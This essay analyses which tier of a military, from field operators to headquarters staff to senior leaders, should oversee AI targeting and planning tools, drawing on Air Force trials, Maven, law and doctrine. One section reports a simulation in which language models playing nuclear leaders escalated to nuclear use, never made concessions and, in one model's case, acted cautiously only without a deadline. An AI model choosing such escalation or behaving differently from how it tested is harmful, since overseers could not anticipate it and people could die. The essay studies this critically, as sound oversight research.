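Several of these tools are older than the current wave of AI. Armed forces already had programs for choosing bombs and estimating collateral damage when Ekelhof was writing. Problems in phase 3 seldom come from the arithmetic, so a reviewer there should spend the time checking the inputs.

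### Planning trials in Las Vegas

The U.S. Air Force has tested AI planners against its own people in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams build tools for one planning task, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, use them on simulated problems. This work is faster than building a target list over several weeks, and it borders on the field tier, but it does have people judge plans that a machine has written.

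According to the Air Force, the first experiment, in the summer of 2025, sped up planning sevenfold without adding mistakes. In the second, that July, six companies and a team of military programmers had two weeks to write software that picks the best available weapon for a target. They tested it with battle managers in 45-minute simulations. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the organisers compared crews working alone with crews using the software at the end of the experiment.

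DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the speed gain at sixteenfold. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, presumably counting something different, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, or roughly 400 times as many per minute.

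The quality was less impressive. Ohlund said that the software made errors about as often as people did. About 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single fix would have raised that above 90. Claude said the errors were subtle, such as a plan that failed to use the right kind of sensor for the weather. Noticing such an error takes expertise, whereas any officer would notice a plan that sent tanks on an air mission. Claude concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a human would have to check the plans.

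Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each problem. If 70 percent are valid, 90 of the 300 will fail. An officer who spent one minute checking each solution would need 100 hours to review what the software produced in one hour. In practice, the software ranks its solutions and people look at the top few. This is sensible, but it means the ranking has eliminated nearly all the options before a person sees any.

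The third experiment, in September 2025, involved planning complete courses of action, such as protecting a disabled ship or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were workable. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 percent of the best software tool's plans were workable, and it was up to 90 percent faster.

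Ohlund himself listed reasons to treat that comparison with caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems involving several services, put the participants under pressure and gave them about 20 pages of new material to absorb. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data beforehand. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that someone could carry out, and none of the tools was ready for real use. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers added events such as airfield closures by hand. The tools may therefore have had few chances to repeat the sensor mistake from July.

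Even after allowing generously for these caveats, 97 against 48 is a large gap, and it weakens the case for having the staff check the software. People who get about half of their own plans wrong may not recognise a bad plan from a machine. However, judging a plan is often easier than writing one, and the staff would have done better on familiar problems. Hiding faulty plans among good ones and counting how many the staff caught would show how well they can check plans, but none of these results includes such a count.

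The 2026 experiments gave the software a larger task. In May, three tools from different developers worked in sequence: one suggested what to do about a target, the next chose the weapons, and the last added supporting forces and timing. An Air Force captain quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* said the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. In July the Air Force was still analysing the data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, and had not said what share of the plans were workable. Another experiment in July added rules of engagement that changed during the simulation. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, credits well-designed software with freeing people's attention but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

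Ohlund wants computers to do what a good staff officer does and "package the options for the general". The general then makes a real choice, but only among the options the software presents. Someone on the staff would need to ask regularly which options it had discarded, and why.

### Maven becomes the headquarters' main tool

Project Maven has since grown into a planning system. The Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, brings military systems and intelligence sources together in one interface and shortens the process of finding and striking targets, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to make it a formal programme with stable funding by the end of the fiscal year. By September more than 100,000 people were using it (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

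CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before it existed. One commander approving those targets one at a time, without a break, would have had 86 seconds for each. Analysts may well have prepared many of the targets long before the war, and a headquarters has more than one reviewer, so the figure does not prove that anyone was careless. But it seems unlikely that the amount of checking also grew tenfold.

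A count of targets also doesn't show how many were correct. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the system's early use in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This counts against promises that AI would make strikes less harmful to civilians, but it is weaker evidence that the software caused the rise, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. The software has also changed a great deal since then. To judge the case for checking at headquarters, we would need to know how often Maven's suggestions are wrong today and how often the staff rejects the wrong ones.

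Army instructors are preparing an eight-hour course for Maven's operators, and the staff college plans to add the system to its core curriculum, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. Eight hours is probably enough to learn how to operate the system, but vetting a target also takes knowledge of radars, refineries and what a clinic looks like from above.

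### Two hundred targets in one meeting

A board that meets for two hours with 200 entries to approve has 36 seconds for each. Its members will mostly see summaries, and the summary for the clinic listed as a depot will look like the summary for a real depot. The commander then approves all 200 with one signature. If software generates the entries, a new list may be ready before the board finishes the old one. Dorsey warns that lists can become so long that people under time pressure skip verification or validation. The commander may never learn of this, and may approve the list assuming someone else vetted it.

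Auditors and factories check large batches by sampling, and a headquarters could do the same. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 entries on a list are wrong. A team that picks 50 at random and investigates them thoroughly has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one bad entry. With 150, the chance rises to about 96 percent, but the sample will contain only about three of the bad entries, leaving about 17 on the list. Sampling shows whether a list is trustworthy but removes few of its errors. It also cannot replace the vetting of each target, since the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify what they attack. A team can improve its odds of finding errors by concentrating on risky entries, such as old ones, those with a single source and those close to a school.

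Checking a sample is useless if a bad result changes nothing. If the officers who described Lavender are right, the Israeli army used it despite the errors that its own sample check had found. A headquarters should therefore decide in advance how it will respond to errors. For instance, it could send back the whole list if it finds two bad entries in a sample of 150.

### One database for the staff and the software

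Reviewers at headquarters can have the same weakness as an operator in the field who sees only the software's information. If an analyst vets the clinic by opening the database entry the software used, the analyst will find it listed as a depot and will have confirmed only that the software read the entry correctly. After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Slower targeting would not have helped the analyst with the clinic, because more time with the same entry would not have revealed the error.

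Maven could make this problem worse. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems. There was good reason to merge them, since an official on the Pentagon's joint staff had complained to Ekelhof that different commands built software on systems that did not work together. But when two systems disagree about a building, someone may investigate, and merging the systems may hide that disagreement.

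The remedy is to vet targets with information the software did not use, such as a new satellite image, an aid agency's list of clinics, or a call to someone who lives nearby. The vetting team should be independent of the people who compiled the list, and should write down its own view before seeing the software's score. Otherwise its members may look for reasons to agree.

Such teams need experienced people, and NATO does not have enough of them. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven, told Ekelhof that the supply would never match the demand. AI could help, because an analyst who no longer spends most of the day counting trucks could spend it on vetting. The captain in the May experiment could use the time the software saved to examine one task five times as carefully, or to complete five more tasks. The Air Force presented the extra tasks as the achievement. Commanders at war will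 usually be tempted to use the time for more tasks too, especially if they are running out of targets. The case for oversight at headquarters depends on their willingness to reserve some of the saved hours for checking.

### When a judgement becomes a number

The law of war's rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule has no formula, and the usual standard is what a reasonable commander would decide with the information available at the time. Dorsey fears that AI will turn this judgement into a calculation.

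Before AI, several armed forces already used a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value". If a strike is expected to kill fewer civilians than this number, it can go ahead without approval from a higher level. With a cutoff of five and an estimate of four, the officer in charge can proceed. Officers can easily treat an estimate below the cutoff as proof that the strike is legal, although four deaths may be excessive when the target is one lookout with a radio. AI supplies such estimates faster and for many more targets, and its figures can look more exact than they are.

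Dorsey also expects commanders to anchor on the software's casualty estimates. If the software predicts four deaths in phase 3 and a scout then reports a wedding next door, the commander in phase 4 may raise the figure to six or seven when they should start the estimate again. Over time, commanders who always begin with the machine's figure may lose the ability to make the assessment without it. These arguments come from general research on how people think, and Dorsey's note does not test them on commanders. Its claim that software cannot handle ambiguity or context may also not hold as AI improves. The legal point is more durable because, even with a perfect forecast of four deaths, someone must still decide whether the target is worth that many lives.

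Banning numerical estimates would be a mistake, since a commander without one is guessing. Dorsey recommends training throughout a system's life and safeguards that ensure that humans make the assessment. A headquarters could, for example, require the commander to write down in words what the strike is meant to achieve before seeing the casualty estimate, and show that estimate as a range with its assumptions. It could also require a decision from a higher level when the estimate is above the cutoff, without ever treating a lower estimate as approval.

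Another weakness of cutoff values is that they don't limit the total deaths from a plan. If 1,000 strikes are each estimated to kill four civilians, all of them fall under a cutoff of five, and the plan can kill 4,000 civilians without anyone at a higher level having approved a single strike. Only the headquarters staff is well placed to see this, since the pilots have no way of knowing the total. An officer there can add up the estimates and should have to report the total before the first aircraft leaves.

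## The case for overseeing rules and error limits at the strategic tier

Supporters of oversight at the strategic tier think the most consequential choices are the rules, the error limits and whether to use a system at all, and they want leaders to make those choices before any aircraft takes off. For example, an officer at headquarters can add up the deaths a plan is likely to cause, but someone above that officer chose the casualty cutoff of five. That cutoff reflects a view of how many civilian lives a military gain is worth, and few people would want a planning staff to decide that.

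Leaders have time to order tests and hear objections, and in a democracy voters can remove some of them. But leaders don't see individual strikes, so the case for oversight at this level depends on how much a rule can achieve when they aren't there to apply it.

### The white van

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, makes the case most directly in a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that last-minute human approval of each action is least reliable when the stakes are high, which is when people most want it. He says a human backstop can work in traffic management, where errors are visible and officials can revisit their decisions. In combat, people have little time or information, and they can't take back a missile once it has been fired.

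In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and analysts know little else. Soldiers who spot a white van have to judge it by its movements, its timing, its distance from known threats and anything unusual for the area. Santoro disagrees with the many people who think software cannot make such judgements. He argues that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a person, a model can in principle use them too. If they are not, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for killing anyone. He also argues that a scene too strange for a model trained on extensive operational data is probably too strange for one tired person with seconds to decide.

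Any decision-maker, human or machine, has to trade wrong actions against missed threats. Santoro concludes that this balance is a policy choice, which leaders should make in advance and engineers should build into the system. People in the field would then monitor the whole system rather than rule on individual vans. They would step in if they saw signs that it was failing, such as strange outputs or a drift in what it attacks.

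Santoro's argument is good, but it applies only to an operator who has no more information than the system. The pilot who sees a school bus at the depot gate does have more, so someone could accept everything Santoro says about the van and still want that pilot to have a veto. His point about novelty also overlooks that a person who cannot make sense of a scene can decline to act, whereas software will do so only if someone designed it to. Leaders could require every system they approve to be designed this way.

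### What a limit of 90 percent means

A standard result from decision theory makes Santoro's point exact, though he gives no numbers. Let W be the harm from a wrong strike, M the harm from a missed threat, and p the probability that the van is a threat, and assume that correct decisions do no harm. A strike does harm only if the van is not a threat, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × W. Holding back does harm only if the van is a threat, so its expected harm is p × M. Striking is therefore better only when (1 − p) × W < p × M, which simplifies to p > W/(W + M).

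If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed threat, nobody should strike unless the van is more than 90 percent likely to be a threat. If the two errors are equally bad, the limit falls to 50 percent.

Now suppose that nobody has set an official ratio, and three operators each use their own. Of 300 vans, the first hundred are each 60 percent likely to be threats, the next hundred 85 percent and the last hundred 97 percent, so about 242 are threats. The table compares the results if each operator handled all 300. It measures harm using a government's view that a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed threat.

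| Who sets the limit | Wrong strike counts as | Strikes above | Wrong strikes | Missed threats | Total cost, in missed threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 9 missed threats | 90% | 3 | 145 | 172 |
| Operator A | 1 missed threat | 50% | 58 | 0 | 522 |
| Operator B | 4 missed threats | 80% | 18 | 60 | 222 |
| Operator C | 49 missed threats | 98% | 0 | 242 | 242 |

If each operator handles an equal share of the vans, with the same mix, the total cost is about 329, nearly twice the total under the government's limit. The operators disagree about how bad it is to kill a family by mistake, even though none of them has misjudged a van, so a driver's chance of survival depends on who is on shift.

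A minister should also examine the first row, because a 90 percent limit lets 145 of the 242 threats go. Some ministers who would happily announce a "nine to one" rule might hesitate on seeing that figure. Lowering the limit would mean more wrong strikes. Only better information would reduce both kinds of error. The formula omits the obvious way to get it, which is to follow the van for another ten minutes, so a good rule would also specify when to wait.

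Leaders are also not free to pick any ratio. The law of war requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and a van in a crowded market puts more people at risk than one on an empty road. A single ratio for every strike would be a bad rule, but a short list of ratios for different settings might work.

The formula also assumes that the software's probabilities are right. Suppose it gives vans a 90 percent chance of being threats when only 70 percent of them are. The system then behaves as if a wrong strike were only about 2.3 times as bad as a missed threat, although nobody has changed the rule. Santoro's monitors in the field would struggle to notice. If the share of wrong strikes tripled from 2 to 6 percent, a crew that made ten strikes a month would still have about a 54 percent chance of seeing no error that month. Someone has to pool the records of many crews and send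 them to the people who set the limit. Missed threats are even harder to count, because crews rarely learn what happened to the vans they let go.

### Justifying the system before choosing its overseers

Santoro mostly assumes that the military will use AI and asks how leaders should set it up. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, first asks whether governments should use an algorithm at all. In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and someone to blame when the algorithms fail.

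Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm before they rely on humans to oversee it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with their approval.

For target lists, the agency would run a trial before the war, planting entries like the clinic and counting how many the reviewing officers catch. If they catch only one in ten, the agency cannot present "an officer checks every entry" as a safeguard. It has to find a better check, openly accept the software's own error rate, or give up the system.

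Green was writing about civilian government. Public review is harder for weapons because it could reveal their weaknesses to an enemy. Review by a parliamentary committee in closed session is a poor substitute, but better than nothing. The demand for evidence is easy to apply to weapons, since an army can run the trial in secret and still learn the result.

### How the European Union assigns oversight

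The EU's AI Act is the best-known attempt to write human oversight into law. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so armies can use it as a comparison but have no obligations under it. It covers many civilian uses that it classes as high-risk, including some in policing, border control and emergency dispatch.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, resist automation bias, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a watch list, two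 people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities from this requirement.

So the Act sets the conditions for oversight at the top and usually lets the companies and agencies below decide how to supervise. It sets no error limit of the kind Santoro wants. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so whoever interprets that word decides how to balance wrong actions against missed threats.

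Companies and agencies also have more time than the original law gave them. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law that delays them came into force six days before that date, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and these include Articles 14 and 26. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products.

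### What the American directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) resembles Santoro's proposal in some ways. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input.

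Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including supervised defensive systems that shoot at incoming missiles or drones to protect a base or crewed ship, and semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a person selects. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, which probably excludes much target-list software.

The directive's central phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither this version nor the previous one made clear what level is appropriate or who determines it. Santoro sees the flexibility as an advantage because it allows the judgement to come before the battle. Both readings are fair, which is a problem because one programme could satisfy the phrase with a crew that approves each shot and another with a committee that met two years earlier.

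A less well-known clause in the directive is more relevant to the white van. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions. Leaders have therefore accepted the job of setting limits, but the directive itself contains no such threshold, nor any ratio between the two kinds of error.

The June memorandum ordered a revision by September 3, but no new version had appeared publicly by early December. One aim of the revision was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the memorandum as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a revision compressed testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. His concern matters for strategic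 oversight because if leaders move the human decision to the design stage and then shorten that stage, they weaken the check that was supposed to replace the one in the field.

Congress may write some of this into law. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require ways to intervene in or stop an autonomous system, records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and a central store of failures and near misses. That store would help leaders discover when a "90 percent" label really means 70. The draft also has the Pentagon's testing office check that systems work as expected, though the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft repeats the phrase about human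 judgement without detailing what that judgement would look like. In the summer, Liang thought the bill's passage was uncertain.

Even a precise rule has to reach the engineers. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, took an invented AI programme and a conventional software programme through the planning steps that the Pentagon prescribes for buying software. They list 20 documents that a programme office may need. The requirements for human oversight are scattered through supplementary documents and missing from the forms and reviews that the office works with, so each office interprets them for itself. The guidance on when to retrain a model and what to do as its performance drifts was also weak or missing. This was an exercise on paper, and a real office might do better or worse. Still, a minister's nine-to-one ratio could plausibly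 fail to reach the contractor.

### Nuclear weapons

Nearly everyone agrees that the decision to use nuclear weapons belongs at the top. In Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), the former head of Project Maven, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the agreement is not binding. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment to human control in 2022, without mentioning AI. The Senate draft would go further by prohibiting AI, under American law, from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

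The threshold formula helps explain the agreement. A launch on a false alarm could start a war that kills hundreds of millions, so W is enormous. M would be enormous too if a country had to fire its missiles before they were destroyed on the ground. But a country with submarines that survive an attack can wait for the warheads to land and still retaliate, so it loses much less by hesitating for a few minutes. With a huge W and a smaller M, the limit is close to certainty, which no warning system can provide.

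This reasoning depends on the submarines staying hidden. Shanahan fears that AI could learn to track them and the mobile launchers on land, which would give leaders a reason to fire early. M in the formula would then rise and the limit would fall, even if every government kept its promise about who decides.

Nuclear weapons are also a poor model for other decisions. A head of state can decide personally on a launch because it is a single decision that no leader has had to face since 1945, and in some scenarios the leader would have days or weeks to think. No president could decide personally on a thousand targets in a day, so leaders can only choose the rules for those decisions. The agreement about nuclear launches is little evidence of how well such rules work.

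Even in the nuclear case, the promise covers only the last step. Shanahan found no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought it almost certain that AI would enter the systems around them. The U.S. Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks supply information alongside them. A president may therefore make a fully human decision without knowing that software shaped the report it was based on. The Senate draft leaves this gap open because it does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, although a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

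### Where rules written in advance run out

Enemies study rules and look for gaps. A rule that covers white vans does not cover a stolen ambulance, and once it is extended to stolen ambulances, fighters will steal a school bus. Santoro argues that one person under fire will not cope with surprises any better, which may be true of a single decision. But people can change their minds the same day, whereas a limit in the software stays in place until someone with the authority to change it learns that it is wrong. Leaders who set limits therefore also need a quick way to suspend a system. The annual review that the June memorandum ordered for Directive 3000.09 is far too slow for that.

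Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that keeping AI at the bottom of the hierarchy, where it would steer drones and shoot down missiles while people handled everything politically important, would do little to contain its strategic effects. The OODA loop is a model of decision-making by the American military theorist John Boyd. People observe, orient themselves, decide and act, and the results change what they observe next. Johnson stresses orientation, the step in which experience and culture give meaning to what people see.

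Suppose a government lets the guns on its patrol boats fire automatically at approaching drones. A neighbour's survey drone strays too close and a gun destroys it. The neighbour's automatic systems treat this as an attack and respond. The two governments now face a crisis, although every machine followed its rules and nobody above the field tier made a decision. Johnson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems. When the parts of a system interact in ways that nobody can foresee, the people close to a problem need freedom to respond. When each event quickly sets off the next, someone at the centre has to coordinate the response. Automated forces can have both properties at once, and no organisation can easily meet both needs.

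Johnson also cites the observation of Robert Jervis, a scholar of international politics, that even well-designed policies produce unexpected difficulties in such systems. This is a problem for Santoro, because it applies to error limits too. Johnson concludes that AI makes people more important throughout the chain of command. He offers theory but no measurements, and he goes too far in ruling out any useful role for AI in strategic judgement. His point about fast, connected systems does not depend on that claim. The survey drone would cause the same crisis even if every gun assessed drones very accurately.

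### When software advises the leaders

Oversight at the strategic tier assumes that leaders can judge the software from outside, which is harder when they also rely on software for information. American media reported that the U.S. military used Anthropic's chatbot Claude during the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in preparing an operation against Iran's supreme leader. According to Desmarais in *AI on the battlefield*, one policy analyst thought Claude had probably done mundane work, such as going through satellite images. Even if that is right, the selection of images can influence what a leader believes. As a simple precaution, Shanahan suggests requiring staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

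*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence of how language models behave when they make strategic decisions themselves. In its simulation, three models played one another as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choices. The signal and the action did not have to match. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

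| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war | Won, no deadline | Won, with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

In 95 percent of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or went further. After a nuclear move, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out war occurred in just three cases, so the figures for it look worse than they are. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times when an accident turned a smaller nuclear move into the largest one.

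GPT-5.2's change of behaviour matters more for oversight. In games without a deadline, it used battlefield nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won most of its matches. An official who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may explain part of the change. The percentages are also rough because there were so few games.

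No humans played in the study, so it cannot show whether human leaders would have done better. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. History also suggests that human leaders are more restrained, since none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several severe crises. But those leaders knew that real people would die, whereas the models were playing a game in which one side had a leader described as risk-tolerant. Newer models may also play differently. And Payne's models made the decisions themselves, so his results do not show how a president would respond if a model advised the same moves.

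Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. A model used to advise a president may also leave concessions off the list of options it prepares. The president's staff could test for this before a crisis by giving the model scenarios, some with deadlines, in which a small concession is plainly the best move, and checking whether it appears on the list.

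## The case for dividing oversight among the tiers

People at every tier had a chance to save the clinic that the database listed as a depot, but none of them could have done another tier's job. Supporters of divided oversight conclude that each tier should check what only it can judge, instead of the organisation picking one tier to do all the oversight.

Under this division, the three tiers each check something different rather than repeating the same check. A minister who watches the pilot's video adds little, and so does a pilot who rereads the analyst's file. Armies are the obvious model for the division because they have argued since the nineteenth century about who should decide what.

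### Purpose, limits and a free hand

In mission command, a superior states what a task should achieve, why it matters and what limits apply, and the subordinate chooses how to do it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the idea to Prussian generals who found that battles had become too spread out and too fast to direct from one place. It quotes John Boyd, who developed the OODA loop, comparing the arrangement to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to leave wide freedom over the method.

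The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War. An American wing was waiting in Turkey, and nobody knew whether the Turkish government would let it fight. The air headquarters therefore left the wing out of most of its planning and gave the wing's commander, Brigadier General Lee Downer, three broad tasks: to attack air bases in northern Iraq, tie down ground forces near the Turkish border, and hit nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. Downer's wing planned its own attacks four to seven days ahead and flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. The headquarters kept authority over the wing's operational plans and occasionally ordered a particular mission.

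Downer had a lot of freedom, but under the doctrine a subordinate may not accept more risk than the superior allows. Superiors also remain responsible for the authority they delegate, so a general who lets a captain choose the targets still answers for the choice. The same would presumably hold if the general let software choose them.

Air forces also divide decisions among levels of command. A small number of aircraft can cover a whole theatre and every ground commander wants them, so the American formula used to be "centralized control, decentralized execution", in which one headquarters allocated the aircraft and the crews worked out how to fly the mission. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force rewrites basic doctrine, focuses on mission command, airpower evolution* reports that the service changed this in 2021 to "centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution". Under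 distributed control, the top commander hands some planning, coordination and assessment to subordinate headquarters elsewhere, which can then carry on if an enemy cuts their links to the top.

The doctrine also describes what happens when headquarters keeps too much control. In Operation Linebacker II, the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, Strategic Air Command planned most of the B-52 missions from Nebraska. It sent the bombers to Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude in successive attacks, and even told the crews how steeply to bank after releasing their bombs. The crews knew that these orders were causing aircraft losses, but headquarters would not listen to them. The North Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 B-52s. The lesson for AI oversight is that dividing the work among tiers fails if reports from the lower tiers don't change decisions higher up.

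These cases illustrate mission command but don't test it, because they were chosen for a manual that promotes it. The U.S. Air Force also admits that it centralised in recent decades while its doctrine favoured decentralisation. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, then head of the army's training command, said that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere". Using mission command as a model for overseeing AI would mean adopting a practice that armies find hard even among people.

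### Decisions that commanders keep

Under American doctrine, mission command is a poor fit for nuclear operations and for some cyber and space operations, where consistency matters more than initiative. Commanders may also decline to delegate a decision because it carries strategic risk, uses scarce resources, or requires knowledge their subordinates lack.

Such exceptions tend to multiply. Galey (2026), in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, warns that if staffs treat every target as politically sensitive, every decision ends up at the top. Galey, a U.S. Air Force major who has spent much of his career directing aircraft in the air, wants a small written list of decisions reserved for the top. It would cover actions that carry a high risk of escalation, use extremely scarce assets or have irreversible strategic consequences. An officer who wanted to keep any other decision at the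 top would have to justify doing so.

Expected civilian harm is the best-known reason for referring a decision about a strike to a higher level of command. Armed forces that use a casualty cutoff do this when the expected number of civilian casualties exceeds it. The Pentagon dropped these cutoffs from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the outlet that a cutoff, or something like it, is critical because it forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The Pentagon maintains that its method of estimating harm is rigorous. It still trains people in that method, and the Joint Staff (2026) issued a syllabus for the course in August.

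One advantage of a cutoff is that software can apply it automatically and send difficult cases to a person with more authority. But if the same software produces the estimate that is compared with the cutoff, its errors affect which cases that person sees. A strike that will kill forty people stays with the junior officer if the software predicts four deaths. A reserved list should therefore include some triggers that don't depend on the software's forecast, such as a hospital within 500 metres, a border within ten kilometres or evidence more than a month old.

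Reserving a decision for a senior official can also endanger lives. In March 1994, Bosnian Serb artillery fired on French peacekeepers near Bihac, and two American A-10 attack aircraft arrived within minutes of the call for help. Only the UN Secretary-General's representative could approve the strike, and he spent hours seeking a political solution before approving it at midnight. By then the crews had trouble with the weather and with finding the guns again, and the mission was over. Many French soldiers were injured in the meantime. The decision may have belonged with a diplomat, since a strike could have widened the war, but the UN lacked a rule for what the pilots could do while they waited.

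### Layered oversight of AI

The best evidence that oversight is already divided in practice comes from Ekelhof, who found that control was spread across all the phases of targeting. A decision at one stage limits the choices at later ones. If an analyst's software never displays a relay station, the commander cannot choose it as a target and the pilot cannot refuse to strike it. Ekelhof also cites research on U.S. drone operations in Pakistan and Afghanistan by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American institute, which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole process, including planning and training, not just on the aircraft. This evidence comes from real operations, but mostly from before AI had much of a role in them.

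Ilse Verdiesen, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, laid out the same idea as a grid. The columns are the periods before, during and after a weapon's use, and the rows are the technology, the people who work with it, and the institutions that supervise both. For example, a political mandate for a mission goes in the "before" column and a post-mission review in the "after" column. Placing the Dutch armed forces' existing controls on the grid showed that no independent institution monitors a weapon while it is in use. As a result, reviewers may later be unable to confirm what happened.

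*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) applied the framework to military surveillance drones, but only conceptually. *Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to Ensure Accountability over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen) adds that overseers can rely on what they can observe before and during deployment. That would suit a unit whose officers can see whether a drone left its assigned area but do not know how its software works.

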